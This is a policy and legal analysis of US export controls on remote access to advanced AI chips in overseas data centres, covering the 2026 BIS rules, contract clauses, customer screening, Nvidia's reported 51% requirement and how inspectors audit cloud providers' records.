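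Data centres that were above the threshold before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports this. Under the rule, the 90 days apply to data centres already providing the service, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says they apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

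The operator must obtain the licence within 90 days, not just apply for it, so it could run out of time while BIS and other agencies are still considering its application. BIS warns that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder for a data centre to buy its next generation of chips.

### Buying chips abroad

Chinese companies that want to own chips outside China face a stricter rule. Since November 2023, they have needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the EAR in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes confusion in the industry about whether the older requirement still applied.

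The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. The requirement has no minimum quantity, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence to receive even one H200. The subsidiary can, however, rent 700 H200s in a Norwegian data centre without a licence under section 744.24, if the site has no other such customers.

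In the guidance, BIS told "bona fide operators" whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR that they could continue using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". The November rule changes this for operators that serve covered companies above the threshold.

It also adds a licence requirement for five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. A Malaysian operator that serves only Malaysian banks now needs a licence for its H200s. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

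Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. They are not exempt from section 744.24. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but it still needs a licence to rent 800 of those H200s to a company from Shanghai.

Governments in the region responded cautiously. Singapore said it did not condone companies that use their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*), and it is discussing the details with US authorities. Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the sector's growth (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Garekar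 (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom. That would depend on how quickly BIS grants licences and how much of the demand comes from Chinese customers.

### How the rule differs from the January promises

| | January certifications | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | China and Macau | Data centres abroad, in any country |
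| Who is responsible | The US applicant, which relies on promises from the buyer | Exporters, resellers and data centre operators |
| Which users matter | Restricted parties, plus users with ties to eight countries | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
| Smallest service covered | Any remote use | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| What follows | A ban for restricted parties and disclosure for the others | A licence requirement |
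| Source of the duty | A certificate in a licence application | The regulation itself |

The difference in the last row matters most to an operator. Section 744.24 applies to the Norwegian company even if it never signed a promise about remote users and its supplier needed no licence when it delivered the chips.

Below the threshold, section 744.24 does not distinguish between military and civilian customers. Older rules on weapons work and military intelligence still apply, but they depend on somebody knowing what the customer is doing.

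### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS argues that companies in the listed countries can use rented chips to train and run models that support their armed forces and intelligence services. The dangers it mentions include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The comparison with shipments is reasonable for training, since a company that rents 5,000 accelerators ends up with the same model weights as one that owns them. It is less convincing as a description of the rule, because a customer can rent hundreds of chips without a licence but needs a licence to buy a single chip.

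Some objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS published it without first asking for comments, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. That does not make the rule unlawful, but BIS has the most experience of how exporters and data centres work, and some of the rule's gaps are practical. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they address the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

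Morrison Foerster also says several of the rule's statements about data centres that gave covered companies remote access in the past are "contestable". The dispute is about whether that access was legal. If Wiley's lawyers are right that export controls did not bar it, operators only have to comply from now on, but if the earlier shipments already needed a licence, exporters could face penalties for chips they delivered years ago.

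The older requirement leaves some room for that second position because it covers chips "for entities headquartered in" the listed countries. An official could argue that chips were "for" a Shanghai company if a Norwegian operator bought them only to serve that company. The operator would have a good answer, because BIS wrote in 2009 and 2014 that remote computing services were not exports, and in May 2026 it allowed bona fide operators to continue using their chips. BIS would also have had less need for a new section with its own threshold if the older requirement had already covered rented chips.

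### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 would not apply if the Shanghai company rented 2,000 H200s in Virginia instead of Norway, because nobody would have exported the chips and an in-country transfer can only take place in a foreign country. When BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", it is describing the destination of an export, and in its summary of the rule it uses the term "overseas data centers".

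If an operator runs sites in Virginia and Toronto as a single system, with 600 H200s for Chinese customers in Virginia and 200 in Toronto, the combined total is above 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's account of linked data centres mentions no exception for American sites, so a supplier shipping more chips to Toronto may have to count those in Virginia too.

For a US operator with no foreign sites, this result is hard to reconcile with BIS's reasons for the rule. The Shanghai company can download the same weights from Virginia as from Norway, but the Norwegian operator needs a licence to serve it and its American competitor does not. One argument for treating them differently is that US authorities can more easily demand records from a company in Virginia. They can also act if a US provider knowingly supports weapons work or military intelligence. But no rule requires the operator to report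 an ordinary commercial customer to BIS under section 744.24.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government control foreign persons' remote access to restricted items as well as exports of them. The government could then require a licence when a data centre in Virginia rents chips to a Chinese company, even though no chips are shipped abroad. The bill must still pass the Senate and become law, and BIS would then have to write regulations setting out which chips, customers and uses need a licence.

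## Writing the condition into contracts and screening remote users

Exporters use contracts to control remote access by users they may never meet. Each buyer promises its supplier that it will keep certain users out, and the company that rents out the chips keeps that promise by screening its customers.

### Passing the condition on

Part 750 has required licence holders since July 2000 to tell the other parties which conditions apply to them, and BIS (2004) specified that the notice must be in writing. The exporter needs a signed acknowledgement only if the licence requires one, but it should get one anyway so that a cloud company cannot later claim it was never told about the conditions.

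The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds the exporter responsible for every licence condition except those "directed toward some other party to the transaction". The exporter is therefore responsible for a condition that says "No restricted party may use the chips remotely", because it isn't directed at anyone. If the condition instead says "The ultimate consignee shall not let a restricted party use the chips remotely", it is directed at the cloud company. BIS can ask an applicant to accept proposed conditions before deciding on an application, which gives the exporter a chance to request the second wording.

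The licence holder has this duty to inform. Part 750 does not require the cloud company to inform its own customers, who usually aren't parties to the licence. Beyond the cloud company, the condition therefore applies only through contracts, and a contract normally binds only the companies that signed it. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which requires each company to include the condition in its contract with the next company in the chain.

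| Party | What it has to do | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Certify the facts to BIS and send the conditions down the chain in writing | The licence and the EAR |
| Distributor | Deliver only to the buyer on the licence, and copy the terms into that sale | Its contract with the exporter, and any condition directed at it |
| Buyer (the cloud company) | Screen customers, keep logs and report changes | Its contract with the distributor, and any condition directed at it |
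| Cloud reseller | Screen its own tenants and give their names to the cloud company | Its contract with the cloud company |
| Tenant | Use the account for the approved work and let nobody else use it | The reseller's terms of service |

A tenant who lies to get an account may still break US law. The EAR's ban on evasion, reprinted in Chanrobles' *Title 15*, applies to any person who takes any action with intent to evade a licence.

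Two of BIS's standard conditions also bear on remote use. According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*, the buyer may not resell or transfer the goods unless the application asked for permission. A cloud company that rents out server time still has the servers, but a reseller that takes over the machines themselves looks like a new end user, and the cloud company should get permission first. The other condition bars nationals of embargoed countries from accessing or using the goods unless the application specifically requested it. An Iranian engineer on the cloud company's own staff could therefore be a problem even if every customer is acceptable.

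Under Part 750, the conditions end for both the exporter and any foreign buyer that agreed to them if BIS later lets the same chips go to that buyer without a licence. Both remain liable for earlier breaches. A clause in a sales contract does not end automatically, so a careful buyer will ask for a term that ends it in the same case. The seller should avoid tying the clause to the licence's expiry date, because a licence normally lasts four years and Part 750 does not list expiry among the events that free a buyer from conditions on chips it already has.

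### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

BIS has already written something close to a model for these contracts in its Data Center Validated End-User programme, set up in October 2024. The programme let exporters supply approved data centres without a separate licence for each sale (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, Federal Register, 2024). Data centres in China and the other D:5 countries could not join, and BIS expected only about ten applications. But BIS asked for far more detail about customers than it does under the January 2026 rule.

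An applicant had to submit:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it
- an account of its dealings with organisations on US government lists
- a plan for logging and monitoring activity
- its process for managing tenants' identities and access
- a plan setting out how much computing power each use would require.

Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the restrictions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. The host country's government also had to give the US government assurances about how the technology would be used.

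Approved data centres then had to report twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January. Each report had to list the chips in stock and current customers, and describe how the operator was using its computing power and what each customer was doing. The operator also had to report material changes promptly. BIS could add conditions, such as keeping out anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or capping the computing power that the operator provided to "entities or countries of concern". The Entity List condition resembles the access ban of January 2026, and the cap resembles the November threshold.

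The reports covered only "current" customers, so a July report would omit a customer who arrived in February and left in May. This is easy to avoid in a contract, which should require reports to cover everyone who used the chips during the period.

It is less clear how much of the programme is left. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split it in two, according to the trade-law alert *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single "universal" authorisation for data centres worldwide, and other companies could apply for a national one. On 26 August 2026, CustomsMobile, an online copy of US trade regulations, still listed conditions for these data centres, including that the operator have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS removed most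 of the Diffusion Rule in November. The original programme came from an earlier, separate rule, so the removal would not by itself have ended it. An operator should still check the current text of section 748.15 before relying on either version.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not set out those requirements, so other buyers cannot copy them.

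### Who the clause keeps out

A seller drafting its own clause first has to define remote access. A narrow definition that covers only people who run their own programs on the chips is easier to apply, but it leaves out chatbot users, whom the January access ban may cover. Including people who send questions to a model hosted by the cloud company is safer for the exporter but much more work for the cloud company. A workable compromise is to require full screening for anyone who trains or modifies a model or runs other programs, and lighter checks, such as a verified company account, for those who only send questions.

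The definition of remote access should also cover staff who log in from home and outside engineers who maintain the system, because an administrator can often reach more chips than any customer. If the contract leaves the term undefined, the two companies will argue about its meaning after a forbidden user has turned up, when each has a strong interest in its own interpretation.

The clause must then identify the barred parties. A list attached to the contract is clear, but it goes out of date as soon as the Commerce Department adds a name, and the buyer could then keep serving a blacklisted customer without breaching the contract. A better clause refers to the US lists as they are updated and also bars military and military-intelligence end users, since no list covers them all.

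A Chinese buyer may find such a clause risky to sign. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue. A cloud company that turned away a Chinese university because of the Entity List could be sued. Describing the barred users by what they do, without mentioning US lists, might reduce the risk, but it would make the clause harder to apply because the cloud company would have to judge each customer's work.

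The contract also needs an ownership test, because without one a barred company could avoid the condition by setting up a subsidiary under a different name. The parties have to decide what share of a customer makes it count as part of a barred company, and how to measure that share through several layers of ownership. Suppose a barred company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, so the customer would pass a test set at half, even though the barred company controls it through the holding company. The contract should instead follow control from one company to the next, because multiplying gives a lower figure with each partly owned layer. A third layer at 60% would reduce it to about 22%.

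The same clause can record where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which matters for the January user list and the November threshold.

### Subletting

The January access ban also applies to a reseller's tenants. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects a commitment that the receiving facility will "manage and limit" the computing power it rents out. The seller can ban the cloud company from supplying resellers, require consent for each reseller, or allow resellers that accept the same terms.

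A ban on subletting is the easiest rule to check, because every user then has a contract with the cloud company. But it also shuts out ordinary resellers, such as firms that help hospitals or small manufacturers run their software. If the seller allows resellers, it should limit them to one layer and make them name their tenants. A contract that ignores subletting gives the cloud company an easy defence, because it can truthfully say that it screened its only customer, a reseller, and that somebody else let in the forbidden user.

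### Logs and audits

An exporter must keep its export records for five years. These include contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records, according to BIS's *§ 762.2 Records to be retained*. Under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, the five years start from the latest of several events, including the export, a known transfer or diversion of the goods, and the end of the transaction.

These record-keeping rules suit a sale better than an ongoing service. If an exporter ships chips in March 2026, its five-year retention period could end in March 2031 while the chips are still in use. A foreign cloud company may also argue that its login records are not part of the export. The contract should therefore require the cloud company to keep login records for five years after each session, so it would keep the record of a job run in 2030 until 2035.

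A useful log records the customer, the person who logged in, their IP address, the serial numbers of the accelerators, and the start and end times for each job. If the cloud company pools licensed and unlicensed chips, nobody can tell which customers used the licensed ones without the serial numbers. The log does not need to include the customer's data or program. The seller would learn more about what the chips were doing if it did, but few customers would agree to that. Without a log, the companies in a later dispute would have to rely on memory.

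Someone outside the cloud company also needs a right to inspect these records, or the seller has to take the buyer's word for what they contain. The seller could do it, but customers may not want Nvidia or a server maker to know how much computing power they rent. An independent auditor can confirm that the cloud company screened everyone without giving the seller the names, though the seller still needs those it must send to BIS. US officials would learn most from inspecting the records directly, as the October 2024 programme allowed. China's Data Security Law makes this harder there, because a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to foreign law enforcement. The contract should say who will seek that approval and what happens if it never comes.

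### Changes, suspension and remedies

The contract should oblige the cloud company to report new customers of the kind BIS wants to know about, changes in a customer's ownership, security breaches, and any plan to move the chips. It should also oblige the cloud company to report its own sale, because under Part 750 a change in the ownership of a company named on a licence requires a new licence application. The main choice is whether to require notice before or after a change. Advance notice gives the exporter time to consult BIS but slows down every new contract the cloud company signs. Quarterly notice is less burdensome but could let an unsuitable customer use the chips for three months. Without a duty to report, the exporter's information about users would date from the day it filed its licence application.

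The EAR itself requires exporters to correct a statement once they have information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed or may change, so an exporter that receives these reports has to read them.

The fairest arrangement seems to be for the cloud company to suspend a customer briefly on reasonable suspicion, then review the case quickly. If it had to prove first that the customer was barred, a training run might finish in the meantime, but if any suspicion were enough, honest customers could lose weeks of work because their name resembles one on a list. The suspension should block downloads as well as new jobs, because a customer who can still collect the model weights has lost very little. The cloud company needs the same power in its contracts with tenants and resellers, because if it has promised them uninterrupted service, cutting one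 off could make it liable for damages.

Finally, the contract needs to specify remedies. An ordinary claim for damages would be worth little, because the seller may lose no money when a forbidden user logs in. The contract could set a fixed payment for each breach, or allow the seller to stop deliveries and support. Without such terms, the seller could do little beyond refusing to sell to the buyer again.

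### Screening a customer

The cloud company in Shenzhen must apply these terms to applicants. Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 64 H200s from it for 90 days.

1. **Identity.** The cloud company gets an extract from the official company register and checks the address, the date of incorporation and the directors. It confirms that the person applying works there and has authority to sign. It also checks that the bank account that will pay the bill belongs to the same company.
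2. **Owners and ultimate parent.** The applicant provides a chart of its owners, up to the individuals who control it and the company at the top. The cloud company compares the chart with company registers and annual reports. Where registers are secret, it can ask for share certificates or a lawyer's statement.
3. **Lists.** The cloud company checks the applicant, its owners, its directors and its address against the US lists. Chinese names can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so it should search for the Chinese characters and the company's registration number too.
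4. **Stated use.** The applicant explains what it will run, for whom, and who will receive the results. 64 chips for 90 days come to 138,240 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. If the company says it wants to adapt a small published model for customer service, a job that may take a few hundred chip-hours, the cloud company should ask what the rest is for.
5. **Approval.** Someone who earns no commission on the sale decides, and writes down why. If the customer belongs on the January list, its name goes to the exporter and on to BIS before the work begins.
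6. **A named account.** Each engineer gets a personal login with a second proof of identity, such as a security key. The account gives access to the 64 chips in the contract and no others. Shared passwords would make the log useless, because it would record a company and not a person.
7. **Repeat checks.** The cloud company runs the names against the lists every day, which software can do cheaply. It asks about ownership at least once a year and whenever there is news of a sale. It reviews the stated use if the customer's consumption changes sharply.

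This order saves work, because searching the lists for a company is pointless until its owners are known. It also puts the checks that are easiest to fake near the beginning. Anyone can register a company and rent an office, but it is harder to invent a believable research project that needs 138,240 chip-hours.

BIS published warning signs for chip sellers in May 2025. One was a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Another was a data centre that could not show it had the power and cooling to run what it had ordered. These signs work well for spotting buyers that intend to pass the chips on. They are less useful for detecting forbidden remote users, because a data centre that rents chips to them needs as much electricity as one that follows the rules.

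In a companion statement, BIS warned exporters about cloud providers that train models for military-intelligence or weapons users from D:5 countries. It said that a provider might need a licence to start such work on chips it already had, and that Americans who supported the work might need one too. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. The risk of being listed gives a cloud company that depends on American chips a stronger reason to ask about a customer's work than most contract terms could.

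### Where screening fails

A cloud company can follow all seven steps and still have a forbidden user on its chips. Resellers are one reason. The cloud company checks the reseller and the reseller checks its tenant, but the tenant may be renting for someone else whom neither has checked. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, has come under suspicion of selling remote access to American chips to Chinese companies. A supplier that had screened only Megaspeed would have learned little about those users.

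A customer can get past the list search more simply by using a shell company. A company founded last month is on no list, has no bad press and has no past to explain. Its registered owner may be a relative or employee of the real one. The cloud company can ask more questions when a customer was founded recently, but many honest AI start-ups are also new, with few customers and large computing needs. If the cloud company turned them all away, it would lose much of its market.

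The most difficult case is an approved customer that works for another organisation. An engineering firm with real staff and an office passes every check, then trains a model that a military institute has ordered. Its engineers log in from their usual address and the firm pays its own bills, so the log looks the same as it would for honest work. Only the job itself, the firm's other contracts or an informant would reveal the arrangement, and the cloud company normally sees none of these.

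A customer's ownership can also change after approval. If a barred company buys a customer in June and the cloud company asks about owners every January, the new owner can use the chips remotely for seven months before the next check. Requiring customers to report changes of ownership helps with those that intend to comply.

A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market in November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Setting up a company to rent chips under another name costs very little by comparison, so evaders have plenty of motive to try it. Screening therefore works best against users who have something to lose from lying, such as established companies with foreign customers of their own.

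### Nvidia's 51% requirement

A seller can also impose terms that no licence requires. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had told its data centre customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The requirement applies only to new contracts, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the requirement, but said in a statement that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology.

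Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction only by word of mouth. Its sales and regional teams check compliance, and the requirement applies worldwide, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report. An unwritten term is hard to enforce in court because Nvidia would have to prove what a salesperson said. But Nvidia has little need to sue while customers are competing for its chips, because it can supply somebody else. The customer is in a weaker position because it has no text to consult on whether a French company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, or whether Nvidia measures the share each month or each year.

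Accounts also differ on what the 51% is a share of. Stan wrote of services, whereas *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) called it a revenue threshold. The difference could be large. For example, an operator with 1,000 chips might rent 700 to Chinese customers at $2 an hour each and 300 to others at $5. The Chinese customers would use 70% of the chips, but the others would bring in $1,500 of the $2,900 earned each hour, or just under 52%. The operator would meet a revenue test but badly fail one based on computing power. Income from storage or web hosting could raise the non-Chinese share of revenue further without changing who uses the chips.

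Nvidia's limit on the share of chips rented to Chinese companies does not cap the total, even if operators follow it honestly. An operator with 100,000 H200s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 776 million TPP, or 65 times the threshold in the November rule. An operator with 1,000 could not rent them 600, although that is only 9.5 million TPP and needs no licence under section 744.24. If Nvidia counts chips, the two limits are equal for an operator with about 1,545 H200s, because 49% of that is 757 chips, which is roughly the government's threshold. Nvidia's limit is stricter for smaller operators, and the government's is stricter for larger ones.

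The 51% requirement also does not distinguish a games studio from a military institute. A restricted party could rent chips within the Chinese 49%, or within the other 51% through a Singaporean front company. The requirement does not make anyone name users, keep a log or limit what happens to the weights.

It does stop an operator from building a data centre abroad for a single Chinese customer and filling it with new Nvidia chips. The operator has to find other customers who bring in at least as much business, which takes time and may require a better site or lower prices. An operator with many customers also loses less by suspending one of them. One that earns nearly everything from a single Chinese company would put itself out of business by cutting that company off, whatever its contract with the seller required.

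After BIS released the November rule, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Keeping Chinese business to 49% is no defence under section 744.24. The warning creates no new duty for customers, but it would make it harder for them to claim later that they had not heard of the rule.

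## Checking compliance through records and site visits

A company that rents out accelerators must record who used which chips and for how long to bill its customers. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that these records can make cloud access look easier to trace than a shipped chip. An inspector can learn a good deal from them without special hardware, if the company hands them over unaltered.

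### What each record proves

Suppose an inspector comes to the cloud company in Shenzhen, which has bought 1,024 H200s under a licence and rents most of them out.

An inspector reads the licence file first to learn what she should find. As it stood in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* required a purchase order with every application for advanced AI chips, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The file should also contain the total TPP (16,211,968 for 1,024 H200s), descriptions of customer screening and physical security, and the list of intended remote users. These documents prove what the exporter told BIS, but much of the information came from the company she is inspecting, and none of it is evidence of what happened after the chips arrived.

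The inspector then compares the exporter's list of remote users with the company's current customers. Any customer missing from the exporter's list needs an explanation, though it may be a lawful new customer. She should take the customer names from the billing or login system, because a list prepared for her visit may have been edited. The comparison can't reveal users the company never entered in its systems.

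The access logs show which account logged in, when, and from which IP address. They can show, for example, that the staff of a supposedly independent start-up always connect from a university's network. But users can hide their IP address by relaying the connection through another computer, and several people may share an account.

Job-scheduler records show which accelerators ran an account's jobs and for how long, so the inspector can tell whether a customer used the licensed chips or others in the same building. The inspector can learn little from them about a job's purpose, since customers can name their jobs whatever they like. A customer that rents whole servers may also run its own scheduling software, in which case the cloud company knows only that the customer had the servers for the month.

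Invoices and bank receipts are harder to falsify than the company's own logs because the customer and the bank have copies. If the company billed a customer for 64 chips but its logs show only 20 in use, the logs may be incomplete. A payment from an unrelated company's account may point to the real user. However, if the company gives computing time away, for example to a research institute with the same owner, there will be no invoice or payment to check.

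Power bills can be used to check the company's records because they come from an outside supplier. If an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, the company's 128 servers draw 1,280 kilowatts before cooling, or about 920,000 kilowatt-hours in a 720-hour month. A much higher bill suggests that some machines are missing from the records, and a high bill in a month when the logs show little activity suggests unrecorded work. Small differences aren't proof of either, because a hot week also raises the bill.

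Network bills are less useful, because a customer's download of a model's weights would be easy to miss in a data centre's monthly traffic. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a customer could download them over a one-gigabit-per-second line in about 19 minutes.

Finally, the inspector counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with the shipping papers. Missing chips are strong evidence that the company has moved or sold them. A complete count shows that all 1,024 chips were in the building that day, but not who uses them, because a forbidden user in another city could be running a job on them during the count.

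### Reconciling the capacity

The count does give the inspector a way to test the logs. Over a 720-hour month, the chips can supply:

1,024 × 720 = 737,280 chip-hours

Suppose the company's records assign 650,000 chip-hours to named tenants and 30,000 to maintenance. That leaves:

737,280 − 650,000 − 30,000 = 57,280 chip-hours

Dividing by 720, the number of hours in a 30-day month, gives about 80 chips running all month, or nearly 8% of the total. Over two years, a monthly gap of this size would add up to about half the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3.

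The chips were most likely idle, since few data centres sell every available hour, but the company's own engineers may have used them. The inspector should ask for evidence, such as monitoring data on how busy each chip was. Eighty chips fill ten servers, which would draw about 100 kilowatts at full load and much less when idle. Meters on individual racks would show the difference even if the monthly bill did not.

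The calculation assumes that all 1,024 chips were installed and working throughout the month, and that the company counts hours consistently. If it rounds each job up to a full hour, or lets two tenants share a chip and records the time twice, the totals will be wrong for innocent reasons.

It also assumes that the tenants really used the 650,000 hours. A dishonest company could add the missing 57,280 hours to the records of honest customers, and the totals would balance. To guard against this, the inspector can compare the hours with invoices and ask a few tenants what they used.

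### Sampling the accounts

If the company has thousands of accounts, the inspector can examine only some of them. Call the share of accounts that belong to someone other than the registered customer *p*, and the chance that she recognises such an account when she examines it *d*. Each account she picks at random then has a chance of *p × d* of exposing a false customer. The chance that *n* accounts expose none is:

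(1 − *p × d*)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of the accounts are false and an inspector recognises every false one she examines. She then needs to examine 59 accounts for a 95% chance of finding at least one false account, because the chance of finding none is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 0.049. If she recognises only half of the false accounts she examines, she needs to examine 119.

| Share of accounts that are false | Share recognised when examined | Accounts to examine |
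|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 119 |
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 598 |

These figures apply when she draws the accounts at random from a complete list, the company can't predict which ones she will choose, and there are many accounts. If the company had only 200 accounts, ten of them false, she would need to check 51 instead of 59.

The share of false accounts may be lower than the assumed 5%, because a restricted party needs only one account. If only one of a company's 500 accounts is false, the inspector must examine 475 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better for judging whether a company screens its customers properly than for catching a particular user.

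Training a large model takes many chip-hours, so an inspector can improve her chances of finding it by starting with the accounts that use the most. A customer could respond by spreading the work over many small accounts. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a job could be split across about ten clusters, monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower. To link the accounts, the inspector would have to look for matching payment details or login times, which would mean examining the business of many lawful customers too.

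The capacity test and the sample do not detect an approved tenant acting for someone else, such as an engineering firm that trains a model for a military institute. The firm really used the hours recorded for it, so the capacity figures match, and the account belongs to the firm that registered it. Because *d* is close to zero for this kind of customer, a larger sample does not help.

### How BIS carries out end-use checks

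BIS inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks. It makes pre-licence checks before goods leave the United States and post-shipment verifications afterwards. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which concerns Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure.

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions, and proposes a check.
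2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.
3. The officer goes to the site, looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor decides.

BIS rates a check favourable if the company is using the goods as the licence and regulations require, and unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to someone else. It rates a check "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, for example because the company refused entry or nobody could find its office.

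The notice in step 2 gives a dishonest company time to prepare. The company could suspend a forbidden customer's access for a week, but it would also have to alter its old logs and invoices.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 took place after shipment and 54 before a licence decision. Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks.

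BIS has very few such officers. It told the inspector general that it had 11, plus one analyst, in ten locations during the audit period, fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Congress.wiki (2025), which summarises bills, still gave the number as 11 in its summary of a bill to post at least 20. If 11 officers made 88% of the 2025 checks, each made about 147 on average, or nearly three a week. That may leave time to find a machine and question its owner, but hardly enough to reconcile a month of scheduler records.

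The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is expanding. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put its defence-related spending at $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure, and called end-use checks a critical part of the work. The inspector general reported that Congress had provided money specifically for more officers abroad.

BIS has kept poor records of these checks. The inspector general reviewed 157 checks and found that BIS's case system lacked supporting documents for 111. For seven, the specialists could not find even the officer's trip report. Such gaps would matter more in checks on remote access than in checks on most goods, because nearly all the evidence about remote access consists of documents.

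### Checks in China

Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications for goods sent to China and Hong Kong, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The 174 in fiscal year 2024 covered 0.0097% of that year's exports. This percentage makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most American exports are outside BIS's jurisdiction and many of the rest pose little risk. BIS made this point when it objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit.

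For AI chips, comparing the number of checks with the number of buyers is more useful. BIS expected roughly 100 extra applications a year under the January 2026 rule. If each led to a licence for a different data centre, visiting every one once would take up more than half of the 174 checks.

The audit also found that BIS often failed to complete checks or follow up on them. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in its case system, and 23 of those had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put Chinese parties with poor results on its internal watch list, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. BIS agreed to monitor the checks more closely. It rejected the inspector general's wording that it "has not taken adequate action" on China, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

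American officers have no power to enter a Chinese data centre, so China's Ministry of Commerce has to agree to a visit. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the ministry arranges visits with the companies, and its officials accompany the Americans. The ministry also issues the certificates in which Chinese buyers declare what they will do with certain licensed goods, though according to older BIS guidance, it does not provide them for companies that are not Chinese legal entities.

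The understanding suits a check on whether a machine is where it should be. An inspector checking for remote access would also need to see the cloud company's customer records and login data, and the ministry could agree to a tour of the building but refuse to share those.

If a check fails, BIS should put the company on its watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of later licence applications. It can also add the company to the public Unverified List. Companies on that list can't receive goods under licence exceptions, and must sign a statement before an exporter ships them goods that need no licence. Under a policy BIS has had since October 2022, if a government blocks a check and 60 days pass without a visit, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

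This policy seems to have had some effect. BIS approved 238 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2023, which began that same October, up from 62 in fiscal year 2022. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions probably helped too. The figures do not separate Hong Kong from the mainland.

BIS has applied its lists unevenly. In the Russia audit, none of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal year 2022 led to a listing on the Unverified List, and only 8 of 65 did the following year. One company had not answered BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist did not nominate it.

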